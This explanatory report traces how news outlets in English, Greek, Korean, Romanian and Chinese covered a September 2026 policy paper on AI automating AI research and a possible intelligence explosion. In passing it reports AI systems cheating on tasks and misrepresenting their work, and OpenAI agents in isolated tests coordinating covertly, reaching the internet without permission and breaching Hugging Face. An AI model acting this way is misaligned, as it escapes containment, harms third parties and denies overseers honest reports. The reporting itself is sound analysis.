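# How the press in several countries reported the Hinton–Bengio intelligence-explosion paper, September and October 2026

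## The paper of 28 September 2026 and what it argues

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), is an AI policy paper by 22 researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy (CASP), at the University of Cambridge, published it on 28 September 2026. The paper argues that AI systems are taking over the research and development (R&D) that produces new AI systems, that this could abruptly accelerate AI progress, and that governments should prepare before the acceleration begins. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. News outlets from the United States to South Korea reported the paper within a day.

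The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The phrase goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better ones. Ord (2026) quotes this argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and adds the step that Good left implicit, which is that the process repeats. One AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on.

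This loop is called recursive self-improvement, often shortened to RSI. It need not cause an explosion, since AI systems could go on improving their successors for years at a steady or even a falling pace. Chan and colleagues use the term "feedback loop", and "recursive self-improvement" appears only in the titles of works they cite. The term entered the coverage on the first day, when Olson (2026) used it in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* to explain the paper to readers of the American news site Axios.

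### Authors and publication

The first two authors are Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, and Christoph Winter of CASP and the Institute for Law & AI. The list continues with Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Hinton; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; Bengio; Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford; and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia and Anthropic. The other authors are Samuel Hammond, Thore Graepel, Ben Bariach, Philip Torr, Sheila McIlraith, Jeff Clune, Sam Manning, Girish Sastry, Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and, listed last, Sören Mindermann of CASP.

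The paper was written in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, an article for the technology site The Next Web. Its recommendations are therefore those of individuals, not of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which employ some of those individuals. Stan also cites a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that Song is Meta's vice president of AI research. The paper gives only Song's Berkeley post, so an article that counts Meta among the companies represented has taken that from the press.

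A second version of the paper appeared on 27 October, so small differences in wording between a September article and the current paper may come from that revision. All the claims that Stan reported on the first day also appear in the second version.

### How the loop would work

Chan and colleagues start with the work AI already does. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and at Anthropic they completed about a quarter of R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues expect AI to do much more of this work within a few years, and think the possibility of full automation in that time should be taken seriously. They consider AI research unusually easy to automate because it happens almost entirely on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is best understood by the companies that want to automate it. They also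 note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that high benchmark scores do not always bring practical gains.

The authors next consider the size of the research workforce. People take years to train, but a company can copy an AI system and run the copies side by side. Once AI reaches the level of an expert researcher, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now. The authors do not know how much this would speed up AI progress, but they reason that if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically.

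This enlarged workforce then builds faster and more capable AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Older technologies have similar loops. Better chips run better chip-design tools, for instance, but engineers still do most of the designing. The authors think AI may differ because it would replace people on a growing share of the tasks, so each advance would speed up more of the process.

They confine the argument to software, meaning better algorithms, code, data and training methods on a roughly fixed stock of computers. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware depends on factories and construction that take years. They add that hardware improvements would make an explosion even more likely.

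Little of this reasoning was new in September 2026. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published eighteen months earlier by two of the same authors, had already covered the feedback loop, the returns to software research, and the limits that computing power and training time might set. The 2026 paper added newer evidence from inside the companies and a list of signatories that made it newsworthy.

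### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues concede that four things could slow an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that inherently take time. They acknowledge that their evidence on these is uneven.

Diminishing returns set in when the easy discoveries are gone and each further step costs more work. To weigh this, the authors use a model from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Software quality then grows as

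dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ expresses how much additional labour adds to progress, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Under full automation, better software supplies more researchers or abler ones, so the authors set *E* proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and the outcome turns on the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. If r is above one, each improvement brings the next one sooner. At exactly one, progress holds its pace, and below one it fades.

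The estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, who used the history of three subfields of AI research. All three central values are above one, but in two of the subfields the 90 per cent credible interval includes values below one. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Computation has physical limits, so r must eventually fall below one, but nobody knows how much progress would come first. The paper has more evidence for this friction than for any other, and that evidence supports saying that an intelligence explosion "could" happen rather than that it "will".

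The evidence on computing power is divided. Researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to train finished systems. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is not possible. If small experiments predict well enough what will work at full scale, computing power is less of an obstacle. The authors write that they need more data to settle the matter, so the central claim could still prove wrong on this point.

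Training data is a related limit. Internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress for long, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for systems that outperform them. AI systems now learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, because a computer can quickly check whether they succeeded. The same may be possible in AI research. Progress could lag in biology, where a test can require a slow and costly experiment.

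The authors rely on a theoretical model by Davidson, Korinek and others, in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes the bottleneck created by tasks that resist automation. That model assumes automated research on hardware as well as software, so it supports the software-only case indirectly at best, and no one has good data on which tasks will resist automation. The time problem comes mainly from training runs, which can last three months or more. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving one model instead of training new ones from scratch, but it is unclear how much progress they could make that way.

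Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion, consistent with the evidence so far. They write that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold needed for one to begin, although newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Benefits and dangers

The benefits of an intelligence explosion are those that AI might bring anyway, but years or decades sooner. The paper mentions medical cures and new technologies such as large-scale manufacturing atom by atom. Its discussion of social effects has one sentence on these benefits and several paragraphs on the dangers, so a news report that mentions the cures only briefly roughly matches the paper's balance.

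They sort the dangers into three groups. One is change that happens too fast for society to steer it and adapt. Biological attacks, cyberattacks and upheaval in the labour market could all come sooner, and defences might not speed up as much. For example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time.

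Another risk is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system whose aims differ from its makers' could corrupt the development of its successors or break out of the environment meant to contain it. As an example of such a breakout, the paper cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another, coordinated through an improvised message board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper introduces human extinction here, at the end of a chain of conditions: weaker oversight raises the risk of losing control, which could lead to a range of catastrophes, the most extreme of which is the marginalisation or extinction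 of humanity.

The remaining group concerns power. Checks within and between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that prospect could tempt its rivals to strike first. A government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or consolidate power.

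The paper also gives several reasons why events might go better than these dangers suggest. AI could surpass people in a few fields long before it does in general, which would give society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation would still slow the spread of new technology. AI might also speed up safety research, and if powerful systems spread widely, that might prevent any single actor from gaining a decisive lead.

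### What the authors ask of governments

The paper's first priority is to let governments see what is happening inside AI companies. Companies use their newest AI systems internally before anyone outside sees them, so governments could miss the beginning of an intelligence explosion. The paper proposes that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports on how much research AI does, how fast AI is improving, how people oversee the systems and what incidents occur. Independent evaluators could also test systems before a company uses them internally, or auditors could work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

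The second is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. The options include safety requirements that must be met before further development, limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, isolated computer networks for risky work, and the means to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Between countries, the authors suggest sharing information on incidents, running war games, and preparing agreements to pace AI progress and tools to verify them. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

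The third priority is preparation, which covers emergency plans for mass job losses, international instability or a loss of control; medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks; safeguards on governments' own use of AI; and tools that let citizens detect and contest unlawful uses. Most of the specific measures under all three headings follow the words "should consider". The authors ask for the ability to slow or pause some work, but they do not call for a halt to AI development now.

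### The summary at GovAI and the rule for coverage

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a web page of the same date, gave journalists a shorter text to work from. It condenses the paper into a few paragraphs, often in blunter wording. It replaces the paper's "superhuman" AI with "superintelligent" systems that might "irreversibly escape human control", and describes the limits on rising capabilities as a "speed limit". It also names pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It is milder in one respect, mentioning the marginalisation of humanity but not extinction. The only frictions it includes are diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. An article that mentions extinction, scarce computing power or long training runs therefore probably took those points from the paper itself, or from another outlet that had read it.

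An article counts as a report of the paper only if it names the paper, describes it unmistakably or quotes it. The Korean article *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026) counts although it never gives the paper's title, because the reporter, Jeong Seung-pil, attributes the warning to a joint paper by 22 researchers and cites CASP, and no other document fits. A quotation of the closing line, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close", is equally good evidence. A secondhand report, written mainly from another outlet's article, counts on the same terms.

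An article that covers the same subject or mentions Hinton is not necessarily about the paper. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) has a photograph of Hinton and a warning that most people could die, but it appeared on 10 September, before the paper existed, and concerns a statement by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Even a text published on the same day as the paper may be about something else. On 28 September, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), but was responding to a joint declaration by heads of state.

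## The first reports in English

### The news before the paper

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, the declaration Brakel answered, competed with the paper for attention on the same day. Brakel's reply went online at 13:39 UTC on 28 September, about 80 minutes before Axios reported the paper. By then the press had been covering warnings about uncontrolled AI for two months, including warnings from several people who worked at AI companies.

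Much of this coverage referred to the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Chan and colleagues cite in the paper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the first security breach to affect him "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to protect itself against new capabilities.

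At the end of July, employees of the leading AI companies issued an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, and to join international work on technical and regulatory controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. A day later, The Star ran a story from the German news agency dpa, *More than 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development* (2026), which gave a lower figure of 1,171, probably because people were still signing when the agency counted.

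Chan and colleagues took much the same position two months later. Some signatories of the letter went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Axios printed that remark on 30 July, so its readers had already seen the paper's central term.

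In September the warnings came from more senior people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and later one of the paper's authors, wrote on 6 September that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon announced a departure from Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) presented both as signs that AI companies wanted an outsider to impose restraint they could not manage alone. On 12 September, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were also urging caution, and that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing.

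The Associated Press covered the argument as a revival of an old one. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026), which ABC7 San Francisco ran on 14 September, it asked whether advanced AI could escape human control and whether AI companies were doing enough to prevent it. A day later, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, argued that incidents and warnings had brought the once abstract risk of self-improving AI into the centre of public debate, but that competition between the companies could make a slowdown unlikely.

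Pachocki's company, OpenAI, had also stopped training its most capable models when the paper bearing his name came out. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had paused training from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. This pause was separate from the one Altman had described in July.

### Monday 28 September

The English-language coverage in Axios, *The Guardian*, *The Wall Street Journal* and The Next Web shows how the story developed during the first day. Other outlets may have published that day too, so the order below applies only to these four.

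Axios published its article at 15:00 UTC, 11 a.m. in New York. The time stamp is five seconds past the hour, which suggests that Axios had scheduled it and that Olson had seen the paper in advance, although Olson mentions no embargo.

*The Guardian* had published its report by 19:38 UTC, when the Greek news site enikos.gr posted *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which credits the newspaper. The Next Web followed at 20:45 UTC with an article by Stan that links to the *Journal*'s, so the *Journal* must have published before then. It is unclear whether the *Journal* published before or after *The Guardian*.

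| Outlet | Time (UTC) | Headline | Evidence of how it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 15:00 | AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion" | Used the paper and Axios's own earlier reporting |
| *The Guardian* | By 19:38 | In the Greek version: "Godfathers" of AI warn of an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" | Quoted the paper |
| *The Wall Street Journal* | By 20:45 | In the article's web address: top AI researchers call for urgent oversight of self-improving systems | Obtained a comment from Dawn Song |
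| The Next Web | 20:45 | Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion | Used the paper and one detail from the *Journal* |

### Working from the paper

Olson and Stan both worked from the paper. Olson mentions limits on computing power and time-consuming training runs, and Stan mentions human extinction, none of which is in GovAI's summary. Stan also links to the paper. Neither writer quotes an interview, and the only detail Stan credits to the *Journal* is Song's position at Meta.

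Stan's article is easier to check than Olson's. Olson refers only to "a new white paper" and gives neither its title nor its publisher, so an Axios reader who wanted to see the argument would have had to search for it using the authors' names or the quotation at the end. Stan names the Cambridge programme that published the paper and links to the text.

The words "recursive self improvement" in Olson's article link to an explainer that Axios had published on 22 September, six days earlier. Olson presented the paper as part of a debate about self-improving AI that Axios had already introduced to its readers. This made the article easier for regular readers to follow, but it also encouraged them to treat self-improvement and an intelligence explosion as the same thing.

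### A line for search engines and social media

Axios and The Next Web both gave prominence to the paper's closing line about the window for action, but mainly in places that readers of the articles would not see first. News sites often give an article one headline on the page and another for search results and social media links. Olson's headline on the page is about the "intelligence explosion", and the line about the window appears only in the article's last sentence. The title for search and social media begins with that line: "Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself, AI pioneers warn.

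The Next Web did something similar. The headline on its page is about Hinton, Bengio and the company scientists, while the headline shown when the article is shared starts with "The window for action may close". Stan also repeats the sentence as a displayed quotation after the second paragraph.

The shared Axios title changed the meaning of the line. Chan and colleagues write that the window may close once an intelligence explosion begins, whereas in the title it may close if AI "begins improving itself". They also write that AI already does a good part of the work of improving AI, and that no explosion has begun. Taken literally, the title puts the deadline much earlier than the paper does, perhaps in the past. Olson's article gives the original condition in its final sentence, but someone who saw only the link would not know that.

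### Four openings

The outlets also differed in what they put first, and so in how readers would understand the problem. Olson opens by saying that AI is taking over more of the work of developing AI, and that prominent researchers and policy figures fear it will advance much faster as a result. Olson explains in the next paragraph that governments would have little time to respond. Stan also begins with the automation of AI research and what it could set off, although a line above the article adds that the authors want governments to prepare now.

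*The Guardian*'s opening has to be reconstructed from reports in other languages. The enikos.gr article begins with two of the so-called godfathers of modern AI and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic warning governments that they must prepare for a possible "intelligence explosion". The next morning, the Romanian site HotNews published Jucan (2026), *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, which opens with the same two godfathers, two companies and warning to governments, in the same order. Both sites were most likely translating *The Guardian*'s first sentence, directly or through another outlet.

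If so, *The Guardian* put the paper's request to governments in its first sentence, before explaining how the loop works. That is close to the authors' purpose, since they wrote the paper for policymakers. It is less certain that the newspaper's headline also included the line about the window. The Greek headline includes it but the Romanian one does not, so the Greek editor may have moved it up from the body of the article.

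The *Journal*'s web address suggests yet another emphasis. Such addresses usually follow a headline, though not always the final one. This one mentions researchers calling for "urgent oversight" of AI systems that improve themselves, but it omits the word "explosion" and the names of Hinton and Bengio, and does not indicate how dramatic a change the researchers have in mind.

### Dawn Song's comment

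The *Journal* also obtained a comment from Song, one of the paper's authors. The comment appears in the Korean article by 정, published in Seoul at 08:51 on 29 September, when it was still the evening of 28 September in New York. Song said that monitoring the work of AI agents now takes AI, because there are limits to what people can monitor by themselves. This wording is translated back from Korean, so the *Journal*'s exact words may differ.

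Song's remark was new material. The paper predicts that human oversight will weaken as automation spreads, whereas Song said that people already cannot keep up with the agents unaided. The remark does not show that an intelligence explosion is likely, but it gives a practical reason for the oversight in the *Journal*'s headline. It also points to a problem with that remedy, because an AI system used as a monitor may itself be unreliable.

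*The Guardian* may have interviewed authors as well. The Greek article quotes only the paper, including a long sentence on the erosion of checks between states, companies and branches of government. It is good evidence that *The Guardian* printed the material it includes, but its byline credits an editor, Katerina Chamaleli, with preparing the text, and an editor shortening a foreign report could easily have cut quotes from other sources.

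### Which reports mentioned the incidents

Axios linked the paper to its own earlier reporting. Olson writes that the warning came after Axios revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Olson adds that most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, but that they raise questions about how far any leading developer can control its technology. The next sentence returns to the researchers' warning that society is unprepared. The words "comes after" establish only the order of events, but a reader could easily conclude that the incidents prompted the paper.

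Stan used an incident the authors had chosen, the breach of Hugging Face, and said it involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents. The article adds that OpenAI has "since" paused training of its most capable models. That is accurate, but putting the two sentences side by side makes the pause look like a direct response to the breach. The pause then in force began about two months after the breach, and OpenAI attributed it to another model's internet access.

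The Greek version of *The Guardian*'s story reports the paper without mentioning Hugging Face, the July letter or OpenAI's pause. 정, who drew on the *Journal* in writing for Korean readers, does not describe any incidents either, but opens by calling the paper yet another warning that AI could escape human control.

Because of this choice, Axios and The Next Web presented the paper as part of a crisis already under way at the companies, while the Greek article presented it as a forecast. The incidents support the paper's concern that people could lose control of AI systems. They have little bearing on its central argument about accelerating progress, because a breakout from a test environment is not evidence about diminishing returns or the supply of computing power.

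## How the story reached other languages

Greek, Korean and Romanian news sites reported the paper within a day of its publication, apparently drawing on coverage in *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Chinese articles followed in early October, after Hinton had written about the subject on X. On 4 October the portal Sina carried *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), a long explainer by the technology outlet DeepTech深科技. 梦瑶 (Mengyao) covered the paper for QbitAI, an outlet that specialises in AI, in *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文* (2026), and the portal ifeng carried that article the next day. 董 (Dong Jing) covered it for the financial news site Wallstreetcn in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*.

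All six articles meet the rule for coverage. The three Chinese articles give the paper's title, and enikos.gr quotes its closing line. 정 and Jucan describe the authors and their warning in enough detail to rule out any other document.

| Report | Published (local time) | Headline in translation | Evidence of its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| enikos.gr, Greek | 28 September, 22:38 | "Godfathers" of AI warn of an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" – "The window for action may close" | Credits *The Guardian* |
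| 정, iNews24, Korean | 29 September, 08:51 | The age of AI developing AI… Scholars: "Intelligence explosion, a threat to humanity" | Credits CASP for the paper and *The Wall Street Journal* for a comment |
| Jucan, HotNews, Romanian | 29 September, 11:48 | "AI godfathers" are worried that the technology will see a dangerous "explosion" | Opening matches the Greek article's |
| DeepTech深科技, on Sina, Chinese | 4 October, 17:19 | A year of AI progress may shrink to five weeks, 22 top scholars including Hinton and Bengio jointly warn: "intelligence explosion" is closer than imagined | Credits CASP, and Anthropic for a chart |
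| 梦瑶, QbitAI, on ifeng, Chinese | 5 October, 13:04 | Hinton publishes first RSI paper | Names the paper |
| 董, Wallstreetcn, Chinese | 19:26, probably on 5 October | "AI godfather" Hinton's first RSI paper: a year of today's AI progress may take only five weeks in future, and humanity's window may already be short | Names the paper and Hinton's post on X |

Wallstreetcn's page shows a time but no date. The article shares several passages with QbitAI's, which appeared on ifeng at 13:04 on 5 October, so Wallstreetcn most likely published it that evening.

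### Greek and Romanian: through *The Guardian*

Enikos.gr published the Greek article about four and a half hours after Axios broke the story. It credits *The Guardian* once, at the end of the second paragraph, but took more from the newspaper than that sentence. The file name of the article's photograph of Hinton includes the word "guardian". The caption and the text both put Hinton among "more than 20" authors. Someone working from the paper's list of names could have written 22, as the Korean and Chinese journalists did.

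Later in the article, Enikos.gr switches to introducing further quotations and claims with "according to the report" or "the report says", which gives the impression that its editor had read the paper. The article gives neither the paper's title nor its publisher, so a Greek reader who wanted the original would have had to find it through *The Guardian*.

A summary box above the text lists biological threats, cyber threats and geopolitical instability among the dangers, but the article below mentions none of them. According to a note, the site's journalists check the text of every summary, which suggests that software writes it. Chan and colleagues do discuss all these dangers, so they are probably not software errors. The summary may be based on *The Guardian*'s article or on a longer Greek draft that the editor later shortened.

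Jucan's article for HotNews appeared about 13 hours after the Greek one. The first sentences of the two articles, both probably based on *The Guardian*, match even in small details. The Greek text refers to the "so-called" godfathers of modern AI, and the Romanian text refers to researchers "nicknamed" godfathers.

In that sentence, the Greek translator has the scientists warn governments to prepare for the possibility of an intelligence explosion, while the Romanian translator leaves out "possibility". The Romanian headline also drops "intelligence" and puts only "explosion" in quotation marks. "Explosion" can mean sudden growth in Romanian, as in English, so someone who saw only the headline could take it to mean that the AI industry will grow dangerously fast. The first sentence corrects that impression.

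### Korean: the paper and the *Journal*

The Korean article is dated a day later than The Next Web's, but it came out only three hours after it and well before the Romanian one. 정 credits CASP for the paper and *The Wall Street Journal* for a comment by Dawn Song. 정 also used the *Journal* for Song's position at Meta, which is not in the paper.

It is therefore unclear how much of the article comes from the paper. 정 mentions human extinction, which is in the paper but not in GovAI's summary, though the *Journal* may have mentioned it too. The article also describes the proposal to station supervisors inside AI companies, which is in both the paper and the summary. A reporter could have written all of this from the paper, or from only the *Journal*'s article and CASP's name.

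iNews24 illustrated the story with a picture made in ChatGPT, and the caption describes its subject as controlling the speed of AI development. That was the theme of September's calls for a slowdown. The line under the headline, "Oversight must be in place before control is lost", has quotation marks around it, although the paper contains no such sentence. Korean headlines often put a paraphrase in quotation marks, and Korean readers know the convention. A foreign editor who translated the line as a quotation would be inventing one.

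### Hinton's post of 3 October

Only one of the three Chinese writers, 董, describes Hinton's post. In 董's paraphrase, Hinton wrote on X on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion caused by recursive self-improvement is old, but that many researchers at the forefront of AI had only recently come to believe it could happen soon.

The post was about what experts believe. It added nothing on diminishing returns, computing power or the other points the paper's argument depends on. After the paraphrase, 董 writes that data from inside the leading laboratories show AI doing a rapidly growing share of research, and that the feedback loop has begun to operate. This sentence has no attribution of its own, so a reader could easily take it as part of Hinton's post.

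The post connected Hinton to the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Chan and colleagues barely use the term, but Chinese readers of technology news already knew it, so for them the news was that a famous scientist had joined the debate. On 13 September Wallstreetcn had carried two articles with RSI in the headline. One was about how far away RSI was, and the other, from the AI outlet Xinzhiyuan, was about whether Google DeepMind had already achieved it. 梦瑶 opens by saying that RSI has been extremely popular lately and expressing amazement that even Hinton has joined in. Both 梦瑶 and 董 call the paper Hinton's first on RSI, but neither cites a source for this.

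董 dates the post but not the paper, and 梦瑶 dates neither, so someone who read only these articles would probably assume that the paper had just come out. Neither article mentions Cambridge or CASP, so readers wouldn't learn which institution published it. 董 also calls it the most systematic and weighty formal study of the intelligence explosion so far, again without a source, which is generous for a policy paper that mostly weighs other people's evidence.

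DeepTech深科技's headline is about 22 scholars. The article names CASP and Cambridge in its second paragraph and gives the paper's title in Chinese. It also mentions the growing concern about AI that preceded the paper, including a mid-September letter from dozens of Fellows of the Royal Society. It does not mention Hinton's post where it introduces the paper, and only the timing connects the article to the post. The timing is weak evidence, because Sina's time stamp belongs to a copy posted by an account called "News Updates". DeepTech may have published the article earlier, possibly before Hinton's post on X.

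### Why the Chinese articles came later

The earliest of the three Chinese articles appeared on Sina six days after the paper and one day after Hinton's post. Other Chinese outlets may well have reported the paper sooner, so a six-day gap may not be typical of the Chinese press.

China's week-long National Day holiday, which starts on 1 October, explains little of it. The paper came out on a Monday, which left two full working days before the holiday, and all three articles appeared during the holiday.

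Language is another possible cause. Chan and colleagues thank Zilan Qian in their acknowledgements for a Chinese translation of the paper, but it is unclear when it became available. If it came out with the paper, Chinese journalists faced less of a language barrier than Greek or Romanian ones. 梦瑶 and 董 both cite the English title, which suggests they worked at least partly from English texts.

The kind of article probably matters more. The Greek, Korean and Romanian pieces are short news stories, which an editor can write or translate in an hour or two. The Chinese pieces are long explainers whose writers did some research of their own. DeepTech adds measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI that are not in the paper's main text. 梦瑶 goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 argument and repeats Anthropic's caution about how to read one of its own figures. Such articles take longer to write, and editors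 need a reason to run them once the news is several days old. Hinton's post gave Wallstreetcn, which reports it, that reason, and probably did the same for QbitAI, whose headline also mentions both Hinton and RSI.

Neither Sina nor ifeng appears to have written its own article. Sina credits DeepTech as the source, and according to a notice on ifeng's page, a user of its publishing platform uploaded the article and ifeng only provides storage. Copies like these brought the story to more readers, but counting them as separate reports would overstate how many newsrooms had looked at the paper.

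### How QbitAI's comments became the paper's claims

The writer of a secondhand report chooses what to take from an article whose writer has already chosen what to take from the paper. The Greek article, for example, does not mention any of the obstacles that could slow an intelligence explosion. Its text alone does not show whether *The Guardian* left them out or enikos.gr cut them.

董's article departs from the paper in several of the same ways as 梦瑶's. These shared departures are much better evidence that one article came from the other than details both got right, because two people are unlikely to make the same change independently. If both articles correctly report that the paper has 22 authors, for example, both writers may simply have read the paper.

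The clearest example is a remark about what makes an AI system capable of doing a researcher's job. 梦瑶 comments that a benchmark score matters less than whether the system can link dozens of steps and pursue one research goal for hours or days. The comment is reasonable, and 梦瑶 does not attribute it to anyone. 董 uses almost the same words but introduces them with "the paper particularly emphasises". Chan and colleagues write that success on benchmarks may not bring practical gains, but they do not make the point about linking steps.

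The two articles also list the same four obstacles in the same order: computing power, data, the time experiments take, and diminishing returns. Chan and colleagues list four as well, but they begin with diminishing returns, treat computing power and data as one obstacle, and include tasks that are hard to automate. 梦瑶 split computing power and data into two obstacles and left out the tasks that are hard to automate, so the total was still four. 董 then correctly writes that the paper sets out at least four frictions, but gives 梦瑶's list instead of the paper's.

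The two articles share other wording. Both say that researchers can copy an AI system but cannot conjure up more processors, and that no number of AI agents can squeeze a three-month training run into five minutes. Both also say that productivity gains have not "clearly" crossed the threshold for an explosion, while the paper says more firmly that they have not yet reached it.

One claim seems to have passed through three texts. 梦瑶 and 董 both write that, according to the paper, by September 2026 OpenAI's internal systems could often complete research tasks that would take its staff days. The closest match is a sentence in the summary by Chan and colleagues on GovAI's website, which has the same date and almost the same wording. The corresponding passage in the paper instead quotes OpenAI on how widely it uses AI across the company. Unless the paper's first version contained the sentence,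 梦瑶 took it from the summary and credited the paper, and 董 probably took it from 梦瑶. No reader was misled about OpenAI, because the authors' own organisation had published the claim, but readers would have trouble finding it in the paper.

董 did not rely on QbitAI alone. QbitAI's article has no section on dangers or on what governments should do, whereas 董 covers both in detail and ends with the paper's closing line. 董 also describes the breach of Hugging Face twice, in consecutive sections, calling the systems involved by the English word "Agent" the first time and by a Chinese word for agent, *daili*, the second. This suggests that 董 combined at least two texts without fully reconciling them. QbitAI and Wallstreetcn may both have borrowed from some third article, but 梦瑶's is the more likely source, because the shared comments fit the chatty style of that piece and stand out in 董's more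 formal one.

The Wallstreetcn article is therefore partly secondhand. The Greek site enikos.gr names *The Guardian* as its source, but 董 does not mention QbitAI, so Wallstreetcn's readers have no reason to suspect that a phrase after "the paper emphasises" began as another journalist's remark.

### One passage in three languages

Several journalists used two sentences from the last page of the paper, and their versions show how translation changed them. The first, a long one, describes an intelligence explosion as potentially the most consequential technological development in human history and ends with the danger of eroding "checks on power within and between states, companies, and branches of government".

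Enikos.gr quotes this sentence in full, so on this point its Greek readers got more of the paper than Axios readers did. Neither of the English reports that worked from the paper quotes the sentence. Olson omits the erosion of checks on power, and Stan says only that such checks could weaken.

The Greek version is close to the original, except that it omits "within" and mentions only checks on power "between states, companies and branches of government". Chan and colleagues worry about both kinds. A company's board checks its managers from inside the company, and a government that has automated its main functions could escape the checks inside its own state. The Greek sentence still covers the courts and parliament if readers understand "branches of government" in the English sense. But the translator rendered the phrase word for word, as *kladoi tis kyvernisis*. Greeks normally call the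 legislature, executive and judiciary "powers", and *kyvernisi* usually means the cabinet, so the phrase could suggest rivalry between ministries.

The Chinese journalists also left out "within". 董 writes of checks between states, companies and government bodies, and DeepTech深科技 writes of the balance between companies, between states and between public institutions. The shared omission is weak evidence of copying, because "within and between" is awkward to translate and a hurried writer would naturally keep the more familiar half. Either way, readers in two languages heard mainly about struggles between rivals and less about the seizure of power from inside.

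Enikos.gr also translated part of the sentence twice. It quotes the words about the most important technological development in human history near the top, and again further down with a different Greek superlative. Both are fair translations. The difference suggests that *The Guardian* used the phrase twice and that the Greek editor translated each passage separately, without looking up the paper.

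The second sentence is the closing line about the window for action. It is short enough to translate with little change in the body of an article, and it changed mainly in headlines.

| Version | Wording, translated where necessary | When the window closes |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, quoted in full by Olson and Stan | Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close | After an explosion begins |
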